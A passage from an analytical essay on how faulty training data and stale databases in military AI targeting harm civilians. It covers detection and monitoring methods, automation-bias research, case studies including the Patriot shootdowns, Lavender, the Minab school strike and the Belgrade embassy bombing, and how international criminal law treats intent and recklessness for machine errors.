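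This objection is serious because a water truck resembles an army truck more than a dog resembles a cat. Larger models with more varied training did better, but some error remained. Engineers can also train a recogniser with an extra category for "anything else". In a small experiment, Li and colleagues filled that category with cups and skyscrapers. The recogniser then flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but often failed to flag hamsters and mice. An army's recogniser trained with buses and tractors in that category might likewise fail to flag water trucks.

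Detectors may be more useful before launch, when engineers can study many pictures of the intended area together. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024) introduced TARDIS, which groups satellite images from a new place by their similarity to the training data and trains a separate detector on the groups. In 13 of 17 experiments, it sorted the images nearly as well as possible. But it only matched the best earlier methods at detection, and the experiments did not involve recognising military vehicles.

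### Holding fire when confidence is low

The attack threshold is a simple form of abstention, since the weapon does not attack when the score is too low. It protects civilians only if mistakes tend to get lower scores than correct answers.

Lehmann and colleagues checked this by discarding the 10 per cent of each model's answers in which it had least confidence. This improved accuracy on clear images, but the benefit shrank to nothing as the artificial cloud thickened, because the models were often confident in wrong answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports the same pattern with other data, including cancer images from a hospital that the training data did not cover.

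Engineers often rescale confidence scores to match the accuracy measured on ordinary test pictures, but this did not solve the problem. For the models trained on satellite and aerial images, Lehmann and colleagues found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy under moderately severe cloud was 0.400 before rescaling and 0.403 afterwards. A different type of final layer roughly halved the gap in severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. The researchers used artificial clouds and retrained only the last stage of each model, so a weapon with a fully retrained model might behave differently.

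Newer abstention methods may do better. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) reports that its method outperformed earlier ones on several kinds of distribution shift. Even a better method could let through too many confident mistakes for use in a weapon.

A rule that ignores the recogniser's confidence would be safer. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines an armed drone that normally combines its own recognition with input from a human operator and outside intelligence. She suggests that if the drone loses contact and has only its camera, it may have to withdraw, regardless of the recogniser's confidence in the target.

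### Misleading patterns in familiar pictures

Misleading patterns are particularly hard for these methods because they can make the wrong object look familiar. For example, a dirt road in the background can make a civilian truck look familiar. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains that new objects are harder to detect when the training pictures have the same kind of background. It proposes a detector designed to handle unknown patterns and reports better results than earlier detectors.

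Engineers can easily test for a pattern they suspect. They can train a recogniser on the background alone, as Shaya did, or show the recogniser they are testing the same civilian truck on dirt and on tarmac and compare the scores. A much higher score on dirt would show that the recogniser is relying on the background.

A misleading pattern is harder to find when nobody suspects it. Engineers often use software that highlights the parts of a picture that most affected a recogniser's answer. But *SPELUNKA* (2026), citing earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues, notes that such explanations fail when the misleading feature is invisible or nobody knows to look for it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers planted a small patch in some training pictures so that a recogniser would rely on it. When the recogniser made a mistake on a test picture without the patch,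 methods that examined only that picture could not reveal the cause, so the researchers had to look at the training pictures.

A contractor that keeps its training data secret therefore prevents one of the more promising checks. Another approach examines the recogniser itself. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) claims to discover misleading patterns automatically, without people labelling them, by looking for features that the recogniser relies on but that rarely accompany the object in an unbiased setting. It gives examples for freight cars and hummingbirds. To use this method on a weapon, somebody would first have to establish what an unbiased picture of the battlefield looks like.

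### Monitoring after deployment

Drift monitors detect changes after a system enters use. According to a review of the field, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), monitors that track errors measure lost performance directly but need the correct answers. Others compare incoming data with older data and do not need the answers, but they may raise an alarm over a harmless change. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) also warns that simple tests of the inputs can be too sensitive. Soldiers who receive many needless alarms may start to ignore them.

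Some newer monitors are designed to react only to harmful changes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents one with statistical guarantees, but these depend on assumptions, and the monitor's detection rate varied noticeably between runs. No monitor of this kind can detect a concept shift, such as civilians returning in the same model of pickup that fighters used to drive.

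In war, no one may know whether a weapon identified its target correctly until someone examines the wreck. Suppose 10 per cent of a weapon's attacks hit civilian vehicles. If investigators examine 10 wrecks, there is a 35 per cent chance that all of them are military. They would need to examine 29 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one civilian vehicle, and by then the weapon would probably have hit about three. An army could instead run the recogniser on reconnaissance footage without attacking anything, then send people to check a sample of its answers. That would protect civilians better but requires access to the area.

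### What official rules require

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It does not prescribe a testing method, set an acceptable error rate or define when a modified weapon counts as new. A state conducting a review could therefore examine the training data closely or accept the manufacturer's test report.

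Devitt wants to make these reviews more systematic by drawing on philosophical theories of knowledge. In one of her examples, an enemy feeds a tank crew false data showing civilians in front of a building, while real civilians happen to be walking past. The crew have reason to believe civilians are there, but they are right only by luck. A recogniser that identifies an army truck from the dirt road beneath it is also correct by luck, and an ordinary test counts this as a success. Devitt discusses Robert Nozick's proposal that people know something only if they would not have believed it if it were false. Reviewers could apply this to a weapon by replacing the army truck in the picture with a civilian one, changing nothing else, to see whether the recogniser still identifies an army truck.

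US rules for testing AI are spread across several documents. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines the Pentagon's general instructions on buying and testing software, together with newer guidance from its AI office on measures of AI performance and the conditions in which a system will operate. The paper concludes that the documents together support proper testing, but that the core instructions do not yet fully include the AI-specific parts. An official who followed only the core instructions could miss those parts.

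Changing a weapon also makes its earlier approval less informative. Directive 3000.09 requires further testing when developers change a system after its initial operational tests, to check that the changes have not degraded its safety features. The Pentagon's software-testing rules encourage automated, reusable tests, which reduce the work of retesting. Rerunning an old test on its stored pictures would quickly reveal that an update had raised the false-positive rate for familiar vehicles, but not that the system now misidentified a vehicle missing from those pictures. If engineers repeatedly choose the version that scores best on the same pictures, its score becomes less reliable evidence of how it will perform on new ones. A weapon that kept learning in use could change so often that none of its test results applied to the current version.

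Officials can promise more rigorous testing than available methods allow. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of decision-support tools that scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) examines how much confidence current methods can justify for such systems. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) suggests that developers link each claim about a system to evidence, including records of where the training data came from. A reviewer could then see whether anyone had checked the labels, although a complete file could still contain a false test result.

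### Which faults an army can find in time

The ratings below assume a competent army with access to the training data. They cover any practical means of detecting a fault before an attack, not only the weapon's own software.

| Fault | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered labelling mistakes | Usually detectable | People can recheck a random sample |
| Labelling mistakes that follow a pattern, where independent records exist | Detectable at a cost | Officials must trace what the pictures really show |
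| The same mistakes without such records | Not detectable with present methods | Labellers, recogniser and test may all agree on the wrong answer |
| Missing views or known types of vehicle | Usually detectable | Engineers can list what the collection contains |
| Missing vehicles that nobody thought to list | Detectable at a cost | Someone must survey local traffic, since automatic detectors miss many unfamiliar objects |
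| Misleading backgrounds | Usually detectable | Engineers can change or isolate the background |
| Misleading patterns that nobody suspects | Not detectable with present methods | Automatic searches are new and unproven for weapons |
| New weather, terrain or viewing angles | Detectable at a cost | Testers need labelled pictures from each condition |
| A changed share of real targets | Detectable at a cost | The commander needs a recent and independent traffic count |
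| A changed meaning of the same appearance | Detectable at a cost before launch, not by the weapon afterwards | Only outside information reveals the change |
| Blurred or broken sensors | Usually detectable | Software can check image quality, though a sharp view of half a truck may pass |
| A new form of deliberate deception | Not detectable with present methods | The enemy can design it to look familiar |

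Ignorance is therefore a poor excuse for many data faults, especially when engineers skipped an easy check. It is a better excuse when no record could have revealed a labelling pattern, or when nobody had reason to suspect a misleading clue. Even then, the engineers usually know which checks they could not carry out and can tell the commander. If nobody could verify the labels, the commander has no good reason to rely on a reported error rate of 2 per cent and should launch only if the attack would be justified at a much higher rate.

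## Can the people who supervise or approve attacks notice faulty data?

An army that doubts its target-recognition software could require a person to approve each attack, or to watch the weapon and stop it if necessary. How much this protects civilians depends on whether that person has information the weapon lacks.

Suppose a machine wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian vehicles as targets, and a reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the machine's misses one in ten of its errors. In a town with 1,000 civilian vehicles, the machine wrongly flags 20 and the reviewer approves 2 of them. But if the reviewer reads the same faulty record as the machine, she has no reason to object and approves nearly all 20.

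Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. Let f be the machine's false-positive rate, c the share of its errors that come from a record the reviewers also rely on, and m the chance that a reviewer misses any other error. If n reviewers must all approve an attack and otherwise make independent mistakes, the rate after review is

f[c + (1 − c)mⁿ]

The table uses f = 2 per cent and m = 0.1.

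| Errors that come from a shared record | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| Half | 1.1% | 1.01% | 1.001% |
| All | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A second reviewer adds almost nothing when half the errors come from a record both reviewers use. The army would do better to give the first reviewer another source of information, such as a report from someone near the road.

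### Experiments on automation bias

A reviewer can also miss errors she could have noticed because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against other evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on the machine's bad advice, for example by approving an attack on a water truck because the software calls it military. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the machine gave no warning. People can also show the opposite bias, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than they are.

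Until recently, most experiments on automation bias were small, used only Americans and had little to do with war. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent the adviser was said to be and how difficult the task was.

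People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore make a reviewer worse at spotting errors if it gives her confidence in the software without teaching her how it fails. The description of the adviser's competence also affected the answers. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted that people would rely more on an adviser said to have had more testing and training. A false test report hides the recogniser's errors and, if that prediction is right, also discourages the reviewer from looking for them.

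In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets identified the target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country study. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched its reliability more closely than the comparison group's did.

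This is encouraging, but the cause is uncertain. Cadets receive military training and lessons about AI, but they also chose a military career, and the civilians had taken the test at least two years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. Only 236 of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a very small bonus in a course. They were not under fire, and they did not have a thousand targets to finish by the next day. The comparison with civilians also does not measure how many of the machine's errors an officer would miss in a real operation (m in the formula).

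The order of the test may also have helped, because participants recorded their own answer before seeing the software's. Someone who has already written down "civilian truck" has to change her mind to agree with the software, while a reviewer who sees the software's answer first only has to accept it. Armies could copy this by hiding the software's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. This would help when she can judge a picture for herself, but not when she looks up the building in the same faulty database the software used.

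More accurate software may make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. This is understandable, since a reviewer whose software is right 98 times out of 100 can approve everything and still be right 98 per cent of the time. So an army that improves its recogniser cannot assume that its reviewers will keep catching the same share of errors.

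### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews using the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, the Patriot's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and a Patriot crew shot it down, killing both people aboard. On 2 April, the software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a Patriot crew shot it down, killing the pilot.

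The British defence ministry's 2004 report on the Tornado gives an example of faulty stored data. The Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general instead of spotting false alarms.

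Horowitz and Kahn describe the two incidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisation that favoured the automated settings. The crews were in a poor position to correct the machine because they could not see the aircraft, the missing signal seemed to confirm the software's classification, and waiting might have killed them if the target had been a missile. It would be fairer to ask who chose the criteria and who trained the crews to trust those criteria than to put most of the blame on the crews.

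A crew can also reject correct data. Crootof attributes the 1988 destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 partly to a combat system that mislabelled the airliner, but Kahn and colleagues write that the crew overruled the system's correct identification. The US Navy's investigation supports at least part of the second account, since the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. A human reviewer can therefore add errors as well as remove them, a possibility the formula above omits.

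### Lavender

The journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation *Lavender* (2024), for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, brought wide attention to the Israeli database of the same name, which scores people as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that early in the war in Gaza the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army had checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 10 per cent were wrongly marked. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the person was a man.

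If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. That is less than 0.2 per cent of Gaza's population of more than 2 million, so a system can have a very low false-positive rate and still wrongly mark thousands of people. Checking the person's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man. To catch a wrongly marked man, a reviewer would have needed to examine why the system had given him a high score, which takes longer than 20 seconds.

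The Israeli military denied that it used an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later *Washington Post* reporting, think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They say the strikes reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

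The two accounts imply that different people are responsible. If analysts had only 20 seconds, they could hardly have noticed a wrong entry, and those who set the pace are more responsible than the analysts. If analysts had enough time but commanders had accepted low confidence, many of the errors were a foreseeable result of the commanders' choice. Neither account supports the claim that nobody could have known, because the army's own check, if the officers described it correctly, had already found the 10 per cent error rate.

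### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. People chose and approved the target that the missiles hit, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon.

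The Pentagon has not published its findings. Most press reporting on the causes comes from officials involved in the internal investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. Their account could be incomplete or favour the parts of the government they work for, although satellite images confirm some of it.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and American records still classified the site as a military facility. Satellite images show that this classification was out of date. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) recounts Amnesty International's analysis, which dates the wall between the school and the base to between 2013 and 2016. By 2017 the school appears to have had its own entrances, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings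 on the ground.

According to the officials, an American intelligence analyst noticed and recorded changes at the site in 2019. But the analyst's software was not connected to MIDB, the main military intelligence database, from which planners draw their targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes MIDB as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's audit office criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020. People reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry in the database.

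The images used for targeting were seven years old, according to a *New York Times* report cited by The Decoder. If so, they dated from around 2019, when the wall and the football pitch were already there, so the age of the images alone would not explain the mistake. A wall and a pitch may have looked unremarkable to someone who believed the site was a base, since soldiers also play football. The change is easy to see when an analyst compares the picture with an older one, but officials have not said whether anyone did so before the attack.

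Planners entered the site into Palantir's Maven Smart System with its old classification. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff choose and rank targets. The school emerged as a recommended target for the first day. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and people involved in the investigation said Maven had cut hours of work on the target lists to minutes.

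Several groups would normally examine a target after that, including imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg, reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage. This corresponds to the bottom row of the table above. A lawyer who reads that a building is a Revolutionary Guard facility can check whether the law allows an attack on such a facility, but she needs another source to check whether the description is true.

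According to the officials, some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent information. Nobody has explained why they expected this. In the Los Angeles Times article, a Palantir spokesperson denied that the company had to vouch for the data in Maven or find faults in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software was to blame. If the officials are right, the staff made what Kahn and colleagues call an error of omission, because they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound.

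Independent checks were available. An Iranian business directory listed the school, and the Pentagon had specialists in reducing civilian harm, whose work included finding out where civilians lived and gathered. Officials told Bloomberg that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut the teams doing this work by roughly 90 per cent, that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no specialist had reviewed the school. Such a review was routine but not compulsory, and it is uncertain whether it would have revealed the mistake. There is also an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

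Checking the targets would not have taken many people. If an analyst needed 30 minutes per target to search the internet and compare new images with old ones, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 50 analysts could finish in one ten-hour day. This is a rough estimate, and some sites would take far longer, but it makes lack of time a weak excuse, especially since the United States chose when to begin the attack.

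### How many people died

Sources differ on the number of dead. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), an Antiwar.com article, cites the general prosecutor in Minab, who counted 156 dead in early April, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and a teacher's unborn child. Livingstone, citing United Nations and Iranian officials, puts the total at 168 or more. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Iranian state media gave a count of 168 children and 14 adults.

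Part of the difference may come from confusion over whether 168 was the number of children killed or the total death toll. In March, an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News, in *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed its figures. Later American reports still put the dead at more than 150, so the dispute is about the exact number, not whether many children died.

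### Whether humans or AI were at fault

Critics blamed AI within days of the strike on the school in Iran. Albergotti (2026) rejected this in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and unnamed people who knew about parts of the bombing campaign. The former officials said that the compound was probably on a list of targets that the United States had built over decades, and that people would have selected it in advance from satellite images and other intelligence. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software can compare images and search public sources much faster than people can.

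He is right that the data fault was human, since people classified the site and failed to correct the entry. But his article appeared in March, before the investigators had finished, and the officials later told Bloomberg that excessive reliance on AI had contributed. His claim about what AI would have done is also speculative. Maven was already in use and did not catch the mistake, perhaps because nobody had designed it to. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and that this function has already found some anomalies.

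Maven's effect is harder to judge. The same wrong entry could have led to the same attack in 2003, when planners worked more slowly. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps later used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. A staff of 2,000 is more likely to include someone who has seen the 2019 note or wonders about the football pitch, although the extra people would not have helped if they had all read the same entry. The speed also let the armed forces attack many more places at once, which gave them more chances to act on an old record.

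The people who kept the record caused the error, and those who relied on Maven to find such errors, or set a pace that left no time to look for them, allowed it to reach the missiles. The question of whether humans or AI were to blame is therefore badly put. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the programme that became Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack. If they do, the command cannot pass responsibility to Palantir.

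### The investigation

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school, according to the officials. On 5 March, Reuters reported that an initial military inquiry had found that American forces were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, and promised to share the truth "when we have it".

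The investigators gave Central Command their findings in April. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike, and that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned from interviews. An American official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and explained the delay by saying that the failures went back years and involved many layers. If other old entries were still in the database, the secrecy put more civilians at risk, because officers still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the mistake.

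In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. An honest mistake of fact can be a defence to that charge. The Pentagon declined to comment.

In June, senators sought to withhold Hegseth's travel money until he submitted the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Draft defence bills in both houses would force its release. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported, again citing unnamed sources, that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it back until after the elections on 3 November. By mid-October the United States had not publicly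 accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon had not announced any disciplinary action.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency a few hundred metres away. In July, George Tenet, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), told Congress that officers had the street address of the headquarters and had estimated its position from building numbers on nearby streets, a method far too imprecise for bombing. The databases that should have shown the embassy at the bombed site still listed its old address, although it had moved in 1996.

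The later reviewers checked the proposed target against those databases and found no embassy there. An intelligence officer suspected that the building was the wrong one and telephoned colleagues about it, but the attack went ahead. As at Minab, someone had information that contradicted the record, but it did not reach anyone who understood it and cancelled the strike.

In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six other employees, some of them managers. The United States paid $4.5 million to the families of the dead and to the injured, and later $28 million for the damage to the embassy. China has never accepted that the bombing was a mistake.

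Most of those punished had been involved in choosing and locating the target. Punishing whoever used an unsuitable method was reasonable, but many more people had relied on databases that nobody had updated for three years. The dismissed officer may partly have been a moral crumple zone, taking blame for a failure that others shared. Even so, the CIA identified particular decisions within a year and told the public what had gone wrong, which the Pentagon had not done for Minab more than seven months after the attack.

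### Tracing blame through a chain of data

The analyst who wrote the 2019 note seems to deserve little blame, unless it was also the analyst's job to make sure the main database was corrected. The commanders who approved the attack may never have seen the note. If so, no one who knew what it said had authority over the attack. On the Delft group's account, tracing fails in this situation, even though the missing information was in another database.

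The commanders did not know about this particular school, but they may still have been careless, because they had good reason to expect errors of this kind. Auditors had criticised the database, and some of the entries used in Syria in the 2010s had been 10 or 20 years old. If only 1 entry in 500 was wrong, an attack on 1,000 targets would have about an 86 per cent chance of hitting at least one wrongly classified site. A commander who knows this can order a check of the old entries first. If he could have done so and chose not to, he deserves some blame for the result, and so do the officials who removed staff who might have checked them.

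A wrong database entry is also easier to trace than a wrong rule inside a recogniser. Investigators can find out who last reviewed the entry, and at Minab they found a dated note that contradicted it. If a recogniser had learned from its training pictures that any walled compound near a base is military, there would be no single entry to correct and perhaps no note contradicting the rule.

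## What the law, and the text states agreed in 2026, say about machine errors

A commander who knows that some of his target data must be wrong and attacks without checking them may deserve blame. It is harder to say whether he is guilty of a war crime, because he did not want to hit civilians and knew only that errors occur.

### What counts as intent

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 30, people are guilty only if they act with intent and knowledge, unless another rule provides otherwise. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

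Under the Rome Statute, a person also intends a consequence if he is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which could cover some machine errors. For example, a man who blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on its cargo may not want the passengers to die, but he intends their deaths in this sense because he knows they will die. Judges at the International Criminal Court have read the phrase narrowly. In 2009, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, they held that recklessness is not enough. In 2014, the appeal judges in the case of Thomas Lubanga, another Congolese militia leader, required "virtual certainty" that the consequence would follow.

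The crime of attacking civilians may require even more. Marta Bo, in a reply to the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, writes that war crimes of this kind require direct intent, and cites a 2008 ICC decision. On that reading, the attacker must be aiming at civilians. Someone who aims at army trucks is not guilty, even if he is sure his weapon will also hit some civilian trucks.

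Additional Protocol I uses a different word, "wilfully". Attacking civilians is a grave breach, which states must prosecute, if someone does it wilfully and causes death or serious injury. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, this includes recklessness, which means accepting that a result may happen without being certain of it. It does not include ordinary negligence. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this reading in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. That judgment does not bind the ICC, but a national court could follow it.

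Lawyers who want recklessness to count can point out that armies would otherwise have a reason not to find out how often their weapons fail. The main difficulty is that nearly every attack near civilians accepts some risk to them, and the law permits this if the expected harm is not excessive, so a workable rule would have to punish only unjustified risks. Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret definitions of crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused, so they could hardly replace "intentionally" with "recklessly" on their own.

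Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it negates the mental element of the crime, even if the mistake was unreasonable. A commander who carelessly but sincerely believed that a road was free of civilians would have a defence at the ICC, although judges might doubt his sincerity if the evidence against his belief was obvious.

The United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined the International Criminal Court. The court can still try their soldiers for crimes committed on a member state's territory, but their own military courts are more likely to hear such cases, if any court does.

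### One launch and three states of knowledge

Suppose a commander sends a swarm of munitions to attack every military truck on a road during one afternoon. He expects about 50 civilian trucks to use the road too. The munitions hit some of the civilian trucks.

In the first version, he knew that the recogniser wrongly flags 10 per cent of civilian trucks, so he should have expected about five wrongful attacks among the 50 trucks. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one was 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent, which is close to virtual certainty. If he had expected only one civilian truck, the chance would have been 10 per cent, far below that standard.

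He could not defend himself by saying he did not know which trucks the munitions would hit. Article 30 concerns awareness of a consequence, and someone who plants a bomb in a market can have that awareness without knowing who will be standing next to it. His better defence is that he directed the attack at military trucks. Prosecutors could instead charge him with launching an attack knowing it would cause clearly excessive incidental harm to civilians. But incidental harm usually means harm to people near a target, and here the munitions selected the civilian trucks as targets.

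In the second version, the commander had no error rate but knew that nobody had tested the weapon in this terrain. Using it there could be more dangerous than using a weapon with a known error rate of 10 per cent, since Shaya's network lost most of its accuracy in new scenery. But what the commander knew is weaker evidence of intent, because a person who does not know what will happen cannot be virtually certain of it. If recklessness is enough, the prosecution would have to show that he recognised a serious danger to civilians and went ahead without a good reason.

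In the third version, he knew neither fact. He would be innocent on every reading, even if he should have asked, because carelessness is not enough for this crime.

| What the law requires | Knew of the 10% rate | Knew there had been no test in this terrain | Knew neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming at civilians | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Virtual certainty that civilians will be hit | Possibly guilty if he expected 50 civilian trucks, not if he expected one | Not guilty, unless he was practically sure that the weapon would fail | Not guilty |
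| Recklessness | Guilty if the risk was unjustified | Possibly guilty, if he recognised the danger | Not guilty |

Under a standard of virtual certainty, a general who approves many launches can come closer to having the required knowledge than the commanders who launch the munitions. If 50 commanders each expect one civilian truck, none of them is close to certain of hitting it, but a general who approves all 50 launches can be 99.5 per cent sure that at least one truck will be hit. A court might not accept, however, that approving a weapon's general use amounts to directing an attack.

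Command responsibility is another way to hold senior officers liable. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing crimes or about to do so, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent. Bo writes that many people see command responsibility as a solution to the accountability gap.

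Command responsibility is only a partial solution, because it applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. The lawyer Alessandra Spadaro raised this objection in her 2023 article, *A Weapon Is No Subordinate*. A munition cannot commit a war crime, and an operator who honestly trusted a false test report has not committed one either. The rule would help if the operator launched the weapon knowing it would hit civilians, and a superior who should have noticed did nothing.

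### Errors that people and machines make together

Heller does not think that autonomous weapons create a special problem. In Bo's account of his argument, a soldier who attacks a vehicle he sincerely believes is an enemy tank commits no crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller holds that an accountability gap for autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing gap for human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller, because machines should misidentify fewer targets.

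Bo agrees that the existing gap is real but rejects the comparison. Nobody has good statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets, so there is no human error rate to compare with the machine's. States also disagree about how many errors they would tolerate. Bo finds no agreement on whether an error rate of 50 per cent would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate, or whether it would take 70 per cent.

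Bo's main objection is that people and machines often produce an error together. The recogniser learns the labellers' assumption about canvas covers, the commander attacks because of the recogniser's score, and a court can no longer separate the human mistake from the mechanical one. Bo also cites Jonathan Kwik's idea of a forced error, a mistake that a person makes but that earlier faults in the system made inevitable. A commander who trusts a false error rate makes this kind of mistake.

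Bo quotes the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how this works in air strikes without autonomous weapons. The officer who estimated the civilian casualties thinks the commander demanded a low figure, the commander thinks he acted on good information, and each can believe somebody else was at fault. Bo worries that courts will blame whoever was nearest, making that person a "moral crumple zone", as happened to some pilots after automated systems took over much of the flying.

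Bo expects more criminal cases to concern failures to act, such as not stopping an attack, because people will mostly supervise machines. She also expects that courts will have to ask whether the accused could foresee and understand the risk of unintended harm, instead of looking for direct intent. Courts could use a similar test of foreseeability to decide whether the work of programmers and the officials who review weapons caused a death years later. No court had tried such a case when Bo wrote.

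The second change is a prediction about the law, and the ICC's rule of strict interpretation makes it unlikely without a new treaty or new national statutes. It also wouldn't change the outcome in the hardest cases, where nobody could have foreseen the labelling error. A court applying a test based on foreseeable risk would acquit everyone in those cases, as it would under present law. The change would make a difference to the commander who knew about the 10 per cent or the missing tests.

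Heller's comparison is also weaker for repeated errors than for single ones. An army can learn little about future mistakes from one soldier's honest mistake about a vehicle. But when a munition attacks a canvas-covered civilian truck and investigators find out why, every officer who receives their report knows that other copies of the munition have the same fault, and can no longer plead ignorance.

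### What the duty of precautions demands of data

A state can breach its duty to take precautions without anyone having a guilty mind. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, choose weapons and methods that minimize incidental harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Many states define "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. The Rome Statute does not list a failure to take precautions as a crime, so such a failure is mainly a matter of state responsibility.

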